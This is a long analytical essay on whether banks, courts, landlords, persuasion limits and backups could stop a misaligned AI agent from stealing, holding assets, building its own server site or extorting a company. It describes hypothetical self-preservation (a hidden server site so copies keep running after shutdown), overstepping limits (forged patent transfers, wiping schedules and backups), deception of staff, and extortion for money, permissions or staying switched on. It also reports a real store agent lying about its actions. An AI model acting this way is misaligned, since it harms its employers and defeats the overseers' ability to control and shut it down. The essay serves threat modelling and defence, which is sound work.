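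Having a second agent do the reconciliation helps only if that agent would notice and report the fraud, which is doubtful when both run on the same model. It is safer for the bank to notify a person through a phone or account the agents can't access. That person also needs the supplier's name and a way to verify it, since the amount alone may look normal.

The company can also delay the point at which a payment becomes final. If its bank holds every first payment to a new account for two business days and notifies the treasurer on the first day, she can cancel the $1 million payment without anyone else's consent. Genuine new suppliers would wait two business days longer for their first payment. An agent could try to get around the hold by paying the false supplier $200 first and sending the $1 million a month later, so the hold should also apply to any payment much larger than the account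 has received before.

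## Unwinding contracts and ownership in law

A company that is too late to stop a payment can still go to court. Courts can also undo things that a bank can't, such as a contract or a transfer of patents. Going to court is slow, but it has an advantage against a misaligned AI agent because the agent, unlike a human thief, can't legally own what it takes.

### Why an AI needs somebody to own things for it

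In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the author of an artwork. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court reasoned partly that copyright depends on the author's ability to hold property, which machines lack. A copyright transfer also needs the owner's signature, which a machine can't give. The case was only about copyright, but legal systems generally don't let software own land, shares or a bank account either.

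An agent that takes something valuable therefore needs a person or a company to hold it. A legal article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law has accepted owners other than individual people for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Human officeholders have always acted for these owners, and courts could find, question, prosecute and replace them. A court can order the director of a shell company to hand over its records, and jail a director who refuses. It can also freeze the company's accounts or dissolve the company. The agent also can't sue the accomplice behind the shell if he keeps everything for himself.

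Powell, writing on the law of agency, discusses "algorithmic entities" as an indirect way for AI to obtain legal status. In one version, a founder sets up a company whose rules leave every decision to software, and then withdraws. The company could own property, and a court might find no director to question. But the court could still dissolve the company or order its bank to freeze the account, so the arrangement would do more to conceal the agent than to protect it.

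### Whether the agent's signature counts

Suppose a battery maker uses an agent to manage its contracts, and the agent has access to the chief lawyer's electronic signature. The agent signs over 40 patents worth $30 million to a shell company for $10,000. An accomplice owns the shell, which registers itself as the patents' new owner. The shell then licenses the patents to 12 manufacturers that know nothing about the fraud, and each manufacturer pays $500,000.

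The battery maker's best argument is that the agent had no authority to sign. Actual authority comes from what the company told the agent it could do, which didn't include giving away patents. Apparent authority exists when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. An honest buyer might claim that the battery maker created that impression by letting the agent use its chief lawyer's signature. The accomplice can't claim this because he knew the agent wasn't authorized, so the transfer should have no more effect than a forgery.

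These rules were made for human agents, so how they apply to software is less clear. Powell explains that an agent in the legal sense must be a person, and that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, takes a similar view. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson promised in September 2026 to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", but notes that no statute or court ruling yet backs him.

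Treating the agent as a tool makes it easier to hold companies responsible for what their agents do. But it could make it harder for the battery maker to disown the signature if the other party was honest, since a company can't easily argue that a tool exceeded its authority. Mondaq expects disputes over the authority of payment agents to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In such a dispute, a battery maker with a written limit on what its agent may sign would be much better placed than one with only a general policy.

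### When software makes the contract

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether a company can escape a contract that software made by mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the software that fetched prices from other exchanges. Few orders remained on the exchange, and its system wrongly flagged two customers as people who might not be able to repay their loans. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, B2C2's fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

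Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued and won, by four judges to one. The majority held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of a contract. Because no person had foreseen the trades, the court assessed B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew between writing the software and the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. It answered no to both questions because he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his firm if the market emptied.

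The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so Mance thought the answer was obvious and would have let Quoine cancel them.

The decision offers little help to a shell whose owner is knowingly part of the fraud. But suppose the owner wrongly believes he has an honest patent business and lets an agent run it. That agent negotiates with the battery maker's agent, and no human on either side knows of the deal until afterwards. A court that considered only what people knew beforehand would find no guilty knowledge. The majority was also dealing with deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. An agent that runs on a language model may give different outputs, and no programmer chose the price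 it offers. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The battery maker could still argue that its agent lacked authority to make the sale, because even a dupe should wonder why anyone would sell $30 million of patents for $10,000. The agents could avoid that suspicion by agreeing on a price of $25 million, but the shell would then have to find that money and would gain only $5 million. Fear of a later lawsuit therefore limits how much an agent can take in one deal, even if nobody ever sues.

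### When somebody must return a mistaken payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank tried to send interest payments to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Because of a wrong setting in its software, it also sent them the full amount of the loan, about $894 million, from its own funds. The loan wasn't due for another three years. The three people who had to approve the transaction all missed the error. Citibank discovered it the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to return the rest, more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022).

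Anyone who receives money by mistake must usually return it, as Judge Park noted in a separate Second Circuit opinion on the case. A narrow exception lets a creditor keep the money if it is owed and the creditor doesn't know the payment is a mistake. A trial judge applied this exception to Revlon's lenders in February 2021. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in September 2022, in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), because the loan wasn't yet due and the lenders had good reason to suspect an error. Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because so many people thought the company was insolvent, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

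A false supplier couldn't use this exception, because nobody owes it anything. But an agent might use it by paying an accomplice's real debt. Suppose the accomplice's company owes $200,000 for servers it has already used, and the agent pays the bill from the battery maker's account. If the server company has no reason to suspect anything, it may be able to keep the money. The battery maker would have to pursue the accomplice's company instead, which received no money but no longer owes the $200,000.

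Citibank needed 25 months to win its appeal, even though it was dealing with known, solvent investment firms and the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Dickinson Law counted five other mistaken wires of hundreds of millions of dollars reported since 2014.

### Freezing and recovering what has moved on

A judgment against the shell is of little use if the shell has already sent its money elsewhere. A freezing order forbids the holder of assets to move them before trial, and a bank that receives notice of the order normally has to comply. English courts can extend such an order to assets worldwide. US federal courts generally won't freeze assets just to secure a future award of damages, but they can if the claimant claims to own particular property, as the battery maker would claim to own the patents.

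If the shell has already given $4 million of licence fees to a second company, the battery maker can try to recover the money as a fraudulent transfer. Despite the name, creditors don't always have to prove fraud. They often need to show only that an insolvent company gave something away for much less than it was worth.

The battery maker can also ask a court to put the shell into insolvency proceedings. The court then appoints a liquidator or trustee, who takes control from the accomplice, obtains the bank records and sues anyone who received money improperly. But courts usually require a debt that isn't seriously disputed, so the battery maker may first have to win its case about the patents.

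Forfeiture lets the state take the proceeds of crime, and governments often pass the money on to victims. Criminal forfeiture requires a conviction, but US prosecutors can also bring a civil case against the property itself, even if they don't know who owns it. That makes civil forfeiture the best remedy for property that an AI controls without a known human holder.

These remedies recovered most of the money customers lost in the fraud at Bernard Madoff's investment firm, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff had paid existing investors with money from new ones and defrauded customers of about $20 billion, according to *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. By 21 August 2026, Picard, the court-appointed trustee, had recovered or agreed to recover $15.485 billion (Madoff Trustee, 2026), about 77% of the total. This took more than 17 years, and some disputes are still in court.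 Customers with accepted claims have received 17 payments totaling about 73% of what they were owed, the latest in February 2026 (SIPC, 2026).

Foreign funds agreed to pay large sums, including $860 million from two funds in the British Virgin Islands in 2019 and about $687 million from an Irish fund in 2017. Some people had to return money without being convicted of taking part. For example, a group of investors led by Saul Katz agreed to give back six years of fictitious profits in a $162 million settlement. They had paid nothing in exchange for those profits, because the trades that supposedly produced them never took place.

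The US Justice Department ran a separate fund of forfeited assets. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the fund's claimants were due to recover an average of 93.71% of their proven losses.

The Madoff case shows that courts can follow money through many hands and several countries, but it was unusually favourable to the victims. Most of the money had gone to investors with names, records and other property, and JPMorgan Chase, a bank rich enough to pay, contributed about $543 million in settlements. The recovery costs came from a levy on the securities industry, according to the Madoff Trustee's *Recoveries, Distributions and SIPC Commitment* (2025), whereas the battery maker would have to pay its own lawyers. An agent choosing where to send money would avoid recipients like Madoff's.

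### Honest buyers and the stolen patents

The law often protects buyers who pay a fair price in good faith, because trade would be difficult if every buyer had to investigate every previous sale. The battery maker may still be able to recover its patents, depending on how the agent transferred them.

If the agent signed without any authority, actual or apparent, the transfer is void. The shell never owned the patents and generally can't pass on ownership, even to an honest buyer. But if the agent lied to the chief lawyer about what the document was for, and she signed it herself, the transfer may be only voidable, which means it counts until the battery maker cancels it. An honest buyer who pays the shell before then may keep the patents. An agent that deceives a human approver might therefore have a more secure gain than one that forges the approval.

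The 12 manufacturers are in a weaker position than a buyer, because an ordinary licence gives them only permission to use the inventions. In 2002, a US appeals court refused to give a company with a sublicence the protection that a buyer would have had. The battery maker could therefore probably cancel the licences, and it might even sue the manufacturers for infringement, which doesn't require intent. But it may prefer to keep the licences in force and collect future fees itself, since the manufacturers are potential customers.

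| Stage | What the battery maker can probably undo | What it may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs over the patents | The transfer, if the shell knew the agent had no authority | Legal costs |
| The shell registers as the owner | The registration, with a court order | Deals that fell through in the meantime |
| The shell licenses the patents to 12 honest firms | The licences | Its lead over the firms that used the inventions |
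| The shell sends $4 million of fees abroad | Whatever is still in the account, if a foreign court helps | Money that somebody has spent or hidden |
| The shell sells the patents to an honest buyer | The patents, if the first transfer was void | The patents, if it was only voidable |
| The agent copies unpublished designs | Further use by anyone a court can identify | The secrecy of the designs |

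Mance acknowledged that a court might refuse to undo a deal if an honest buyer had already bought the goods, and software can resell assets very quickly. By the time Quoine cancelled B2C2's trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. A patent sale would probably take weeks, which gives the battery maker some time to notice, but an agent could resell cryptocurrency or shares within seconds.

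### Where the remedies stop

An AI can control property even if the law bars it from owning any. If an agent has the only key to a bitcoin wallet, it can spend the coins whether or not anyone legally owns them. A forfeiture judgment would make the government the owner, but the government couldn't move the coins without the key.

A holder may also be beyond a court's reach. Madoff's offshore funds were in places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, whose economies depend on international finance and which therefore have good reason to cooperate with American courts. Other countries may not cooperate, and even friendly courts can take years to recognise a foreign order. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that deal with strangers on the open internet, where failures can arise beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. A company dealing with an unknown agent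 may have to identify the agent's operator before it can decide which country's courts to use.

Patents are among the easiest things to recover, because their value comes from a legal right that a court can restore, and the inventions in them are already public. Trade secrets, customer data and AI model files are among the hardest. A court can order a person to delete a file, but it can't verify that no copies exist, and an agent that holds a copy has no reason to obey. If the agent's aim is to get information, a court can do little beyond awarding compensation and punishing whoever helped.

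Courts would also take longer to unwind the transfers if there were many cases. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled nearly three years after the Quoine trades, and damages were still undecided. If agents signed away patents at 5,000 companies in one month, and the courts could complete 500 extra cases a year, the last company would wait ten years, about half the usual life of a patent. Courts can combine similar cases, and one trustee handled the claims of thousands of Madoff's customers. But those claims arose from a single firm with one set of books, whereas 5,000 shell companies in dozens of countries would have separate owners, accounts and lawyers.

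All of these remedies depend on somebody carrying out the court's orders. A shell company has to obey a judgment because it needs a bank, and the bank would drop it as a customer rather than risk losing its licence. An accomplice obeys because the police can arrest him. Police might not dare to enter Karnofsky's AI headquarters, and in Christiano's scenario the police could be AIs themselves. A government that sheltered the agents could ignore a foreign judgment. The battery maker would still legally own its patents, but nobody in that country would enforce them.

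## The need for people, premises and machines

An AI that wanted lasting power would need people to carry out its orders, as a court does. Stolen money is of little use until somebody turns it into buildings, electricity and machines. Skeptics argue that this work is slow and visible to outsiders, and that the people doing it can refuse. Lee argues in Understanding AI that construction takes far longer than planning, and this applies as much to an AI's own factory as to its employer's.

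Narayanan and Kapoor add that the physical world also limits how fast an AI can learn. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because every round of practice on real roads had to be safe. They also point out that much of the knowledge within organisations is never written down. An AI setting up its first building would probably make mistakes, including some that passers-by could see.

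Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes by imagining a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, even though they couldn't touch anything here. This comparison answers the claim that something without a body is harmless well. But those people would still need somebody on Earth to build whatever they wanted built, and the skeptics base their case on that dependence.

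### What a small server site would take

Suppose an AI tries to set up its own server site, so that copies of it keep running after the company using it and its developer have switched it off. A modest site might have eight servers with eight AI chips each. If each server costs $350,000, the hardware comes to $2.8 million. The servers and their cooling might draw 100 kilowatts, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $131,000 a year. The AI would also need a copy of its own model, which most enterprise agents can't reach because the developer keeps the files. This example assumes it has obtained one.

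The table lists what else it needs. The times are rough estimates based on ordinary billing and stock-taking cycles.

| Need | Who could refuse or report | Could an agent order it in its employer's name? | How long the order might look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | Not usually a new account, but it may be able to spend from the existing one | Until somebody reviews the month's spending |
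| Identity checks | The bank, the landlord and the chip seller, who each want a named person | It can skip most of them, because suppliers already know the employer | As long as the employer pays its bills |
| Lease | The landlord, the insurer and the neighbours | A facilities agent could prepare one, but a manager would normally sign; it could also reserve a spare room | Weeks for a new lease, months for a spare room |
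| Electricity | The utility and the electrician | Yes, if the building has spare capacity | One or two bills, or longer in a factory |
| Chips | The seller, the carrier and, for exports, customs | A procurement agent could, within its spending limit | Up to a year, if the firm buys many servers |
| Staff | Every applicant and contractor | It could book an approved contractor, but probably not add somebody to the payroll | Indefinitely for a two-day job |

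An agent acting for its employer would avoid much of this friction, because the employer already has a bank account, a credit record and a loading bay. At a company that buys 200 servers a quarter, another eight would hardly stand out. At a factory with a monthly electricity bill of $400,000, they would add less than 3% to the bill. At a dental practice, somebody would ask about the first delivery. Even at the company that buys 200 servers a quarter, spending $2.8 million on eight more should need a manager's approval, and the finance department would expect to find them in its list of equipment.

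Everything the AI gets this way belongs to the employer, who can unplug all of it. To keep the servers after discovery, the AI would have to move them to premises held by somebody else, where it would be an unknown customer to the landlord, the utility and the bank. It could avoid the building work by renting space in a commercial data centre, which supplies power, cooling and guards, but the operator could switch everything off, as with rented servers.

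Refusals alone might not stop a patient AI, since it can try the next landlord, so skeptics should care more about how often people report it. Suppose each landlord has a 10% chance of accepting the AI's front company, a 5% chance of reporting it and an 85% chance of just turning it away. The AI then finds premises before anyone reports it two times out of three, because an acceptance is twice as likely as a report. If it faces the same odds with banks, chip sellers and electricians, it gets through all four stages about 20% of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate the point, and a report might lead nowhere.

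One such site would also run far too few copies of an AI to take over by force of numbers. A current AI chip can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Karnofsky estimates that each copy needs 10¹⁴, so 64 chips could run at most 640 copies. Running his 300 million copies would take about 470,000 of these sites. The site would be useful to an AI as a refuge and a place to earn money, but it would have to grow enormously before it resembled his "AI headquarters".

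### Shops that agents have run

Nobody has published a test in which an agent tries to build a server site, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has put agents in charge of several small businesses. The first, in 2025, was a vending operation at Anthropic's office. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

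The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lost money at first. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. *Project Vend* reports that a second phase went much better, with newer Claude models, better tools for research and stock-keeping, and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

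People still did much of the work, including delivering the goods and filling the shelves. Anthropic withheld any means of payment so that the agent had to check with a person before buying. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was supposed to stop the first from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

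In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a shop and a café with their own premises. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The lease totals $270,000, so the landlord was relying on Andon Labs rather than on the agent's budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that one founder admitted that they had helped with the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits.

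Luna found two employees through the job site Indeed and interviewed them itself. It didn't tell them at the outset that their only boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. The OECD database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written.

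By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty and said that people had to approve every decision. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, Luna claims to make most decisions without human input. The clerk's account, also quoted by Slashdot, falls between the two. He said it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI held a checklist. When Luna tells him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended.

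The Stockholm café comes closest to the server example. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an agent running on Google's Gemini arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) adds that the agent filed the tax registration. The café took about $5,700 in its first weeks, while its budget fell from more than $21,000 to less than $5,000. Much of the money spent went on one-off set-up costs.

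The agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Andon Labs blames the ordering mistakes on the model's limited memory of past orders, and newer models may well have better memory.

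These businesses show that agents can already arrange several things on the server list, including utilities, permits, suppliers and staff. But they don't test the most important refusals, because Andon Labs supplied the legal identity and the money, and the agents had nothing to hide. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the San Francisco staff, with guaranteed pay. A landlord or an electrician dealing with an unknown front company would have no such startup to contact about a late payment. Andon Labs has since opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, phones and banking, so better evidence may come soon.

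### Whether an AI could talk people into it

An AI without a company behind it would have to persuade people to help. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They base this on a broader belief that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, because chance decides much of the outcome in such cases.

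The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that first appeared in June 2026. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

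The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect, whether or not the claims were true.

In another experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21.3 pence more on average than after a chat about something unrelated. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The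 difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

The study weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction. If champion debaters and professional fundraisers had been near the limit, an AI could not have beaten them so clearly. But the study doesn't refute the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in 2025 to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily, and a donation of 20 pence is even less of a sacrifice.

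Holding a stolen $1 million for an AI differs from donating to charity in almost every way that should matter. Donating is legal, most people approve of it, and the participants could finish within minutes and never think about it again. An accomplice risks prison, must keep the secret from friends and family, and has weeks to change his mind. The effect of persuasion can also fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They also cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations, the kind that changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

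However, an AI would only need to convince a few people. If it wrote to 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have ten accomplices. But if one in 1,000 reported the message, there would also be 100 reports, so mass recruitment is hard to keep quiet. The AI also wouldn't need to be better at persuasion than trained humans. Criminals already find people to receive stolen money, sometimes without their knowledge, as with the scam victim whose account received the Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million. An AI as good as a competent fraudster could do the same. It could therefore find the help it needed even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of persuasion.

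### Allies, contractors and employees

How much persuasion an AI needs depends on what its helpers believe they are doing.

A witting ally knows that he is working for an AI against other people's wishes. He is the most useful kind of helper because he can sign the lease, own the shell company and lie to the bank. The AI can reward him well enough that the work doesn't go against his interests, or at least not obviously. But he can also keep the money or go to the police in exchange for a lighter sentence. Experience with the vending agents suggests that some AIs would be easy to cheat. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked one into giving away its entire stock, and Anthropic's staff convinced another that they had elected a colleague as its chief executive. A more capable agent would presumably be harder to fool.

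A paid contractor needs only an ordinary job and a reliable customer. An electrician who installs a 100-kilowatt supply will ask about the load and the permit, but he has little reason to ask what the servers compute. Felix Johnson, the clerk in San Francisco, asked Luna whether he would speak to a human at any point in the hiring process. Luna said no, and he took the job. Working for an AI doesn't put everyone off, at least when a real company guarantees the wages. But contractors who don't know the work is secret also have little reason to hide it, and an electrician could give investigators the address.

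Employees who believe an order is genuine need the least persuasion, which gives an enterprise agent a clear advantage over an AI outside the company. If a facilities agent asks the maintenance team to put eight servers in a storeroom, the request looks like any other. The team has the keys and does such jobs every week. Worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the other side had lied to them.

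Employees notice requests that make no sense, as the baristas did with the eggs. They may also know who is allowed to ask for what. When an employee reported thefts from the vending shop at Anthropic, the agent offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. The agent backed down after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. But employees would have no reason to object to a sensible order within the agent's normal work. A company can reduce the danger by requiring staff to confirm unusual physical work with a manager in person.

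Deceived employees usually stop helping the AI once their employer discovers the deception, because they believed they were working for the company. To keep control of a site after that, the AI would need allies who were willing to help it knowingly, or contractors who hadn't heard about the deception.

### Robots

Robots could replace some of these helpers. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise tried to get a commercially available four-legged robot to perform various tasks. The team with Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team with only the internet. The result suggests that AI makes robots easier for ordinary people to use. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could use robots to run a building, which would involve wiring racks, replacing failed parts and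 repairing the robots.

A robot can't report a suspicious order or back out from fear, so each job it takes over removes a possible witness. For now, however, robots have owners, manufacturers and repair technicians, any of whom may notice what the robots are doing or switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control later. The factory workers would be helping without knowing it, like the maintenance team with its eight servers, but the AIs would have to wait for factories to build the robots and customers to buy them.

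## Disruption and extortion instead of holding assets

An AI trying only to stop an organisation from working doesn't need a landlord, an electrician or an accomplice with a bank account. Suppose a company that makes car parts uses an agent to manage its production schedules, and the agent can also change the backups. If the agent steals £20 million, the company can ask banks to freeze the money and courts to return it. If the agent wipes the schedules and backups on a Sunday night, the factory stands idle from Monday and loses a week of production that no bank or court can restore.

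Most institutional friction protects possession of assets. Bank recalls, ownership law and forfeiture determine who ends up with an asset, and can do so months or years later. An organisation's ability to keep working depends on other things, such as backups the agent can't reach, spare equipment, and staff who remember how to do the job without the software. Narrow permissions help with both, because they limit what an agent can take and what it can delete, including backups.

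The agent could also keep the schedules intact and threaten to wipe them unless the company does what it wants. Extortion might get it money, or something that no bank or court handles.

### What each approach needs

| | Accumulating assets | Disruption | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Until the gains are safe, perhaps for years | Until the damage begins | Until the threat is ready |
| Time | Months or years | Minutes to weeks | Days or weeks of bargaining |
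| A safe place for gains | Essential | Unnecessary | Needed for money, but not for most other concessions |
| A believable threat | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential, along with a believable promise to stop |
| What protects the victim best | Payment checks, recalls and courts | Backups and limits on what one agent can change | Backups, and a way to cut the agent off quickly |

The skeptics' calculation about weak checks is reassuring only when an agent needs many illicit actions, so it largely does not apply to disruption. Wiping a database may take one command, as it did at PocketOS.

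Extortion is harder because the attacker has to announce itself. Once the parts maker reads the threat, it can revoke the agent's credentials and shut it down before it carries out the threat. The agent would need something that works without it, such as a timed program or a copy of the company's files on somebody else's server. Preparing either would take more illicit actions and create more chances of discovery.

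### When giving in pays

Let *L* be the loss if the attack happens, *p* the probability of attack if the company refuses, and *q* the probability if it gives in. Refusing costs *pL* on average. Giving in costs the price plus *qL*, because the attacker may break its word. Giving in is therefore cheaper when:

(*p* − *q*)*L* > price

Suppose the agent demands £20 million from the parts maker, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3. If an attack would cost the company £100 million, paying is worth 0.3 × £100 million, or £30 million, so it does better to pay. If good backups reduce the loss to £40 million, paying is worth only £12 million, and it should refuse. Paying is the better choice only when the loss from an attack would exceed about £67 million.

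| The company's position | *L* | *p* | *q* | What giving in is worth | At a price of £20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable backups | £100m | 0.6 | 0.3 | £30m | Pay |
| Good backups | £40m | 0.6 | 0.3 | £12m | Refuse |
| The attacker's promise is nearly worthless | £100m | 0.6 | 0.5 | £10m | Refuse |
| The company can probably cut the agent off in time | £100m | 0.2 | 0.1 | £10m | Refuse |

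Backups don't end extortion, though, because the attacker can demand less. At £10 million, even the company with good backups is better off paying. A lower ransom is a loss for a criminal who is after money, but it matters little to an AI that wants something the company can provide at little cost.

Paying also has costs that the formula leaves out. Experts quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* say that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again. If the parts maker expects those later attacks to cost it £15 million, the total cost of paying is £35 million, and it should refuse even without backups. But a company that would go bankrupt from a £100 million loss might pay anyway to avoid that risk, even if refusing would cost less on average.

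### What victims of ransomware do

The best evidence on these decisions comes from ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the key. Many gangs now also steal files and threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption. According to The Record, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. The 2024 total was $892 million. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. In 2022 it was 78.9%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

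Other sources give different shares of victims who pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, found that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% paying when criminals had stolen data without encrypting it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries, found that 48% of organisations paid when their data had been encrypted, a rate that has stayed near 50% for four years.

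The samples differ, so the exact gaps may not mean much. But the formula suggests why encryption may bring in more payments than theft. A working key greatly reduces the damage, and a victim can test one on a few files before paying, but has no way to test a promise to delete stolen data. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found it had kept the data of victims who had paid. Many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

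In June 2026, criminals stole millions of sales records that the software company Klue held for its customers, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted. According to Coveware, a separate group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. An AI that threatened to publish files would have the same difficulty, because even if it intended to delete its own copy, it could not guarantee the deletion of every other copy, including those made by other AIs.

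Ransom payments are small compared with the damage. All the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025 came to about a third of the estimated $2.5 billion that one attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), cost the British economy. Criminals evidently find it much easier to destroy value than to capture it. This is encouraging for the skeptics, because it suggests that extortion is an inefficient way to fund a takeover, but much less so for anyone worried mainly about the damage.

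Enterprise agents already have a login, but this is less of an advantage over these gangs than it sounds, because criminals can buy access to a company from specialist brokers. The Record reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, though much of the access on sale is of limited use. An agent that has worked in the finance department for a year would gain more from knowing which files the company can't do without and how much cash it has than from its login.

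AI can already help with that kind of judgement. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped to break into networks, choose which files to take, work out from the victims' finances how much to demand, and write the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts. A person chose the targets and stood to collect the money, so the case is little evidence of whether an agent could run an extortion scheme for itself.

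### Demands for something other than money

An AI that extorts £20 million still has to keep and use the money. The victim would probably pay in cryptocurrency. Such payments are hard to reverse, but the AI would need help to turn the coins into buildings or machines. It could avoid this problem by demanding instead that the victim give it wider permissions, keep quiet about what it has done, or leave it running.

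Such demands can look very cheap. With the same *p* and *q*, if keeping the agent for two more weeks costs the parts maker £200,000, giving in is the better choice under the formula whenever an attack would cost more than about £670,000. Even with good backups, the loss could exceed that. The true cost of giving in is much higher than £200,000 because the agent could use the two weeks to copy files or prepare a worse threat, but a manager who faces having the factory's systems wiped on Monday may not take that into account.

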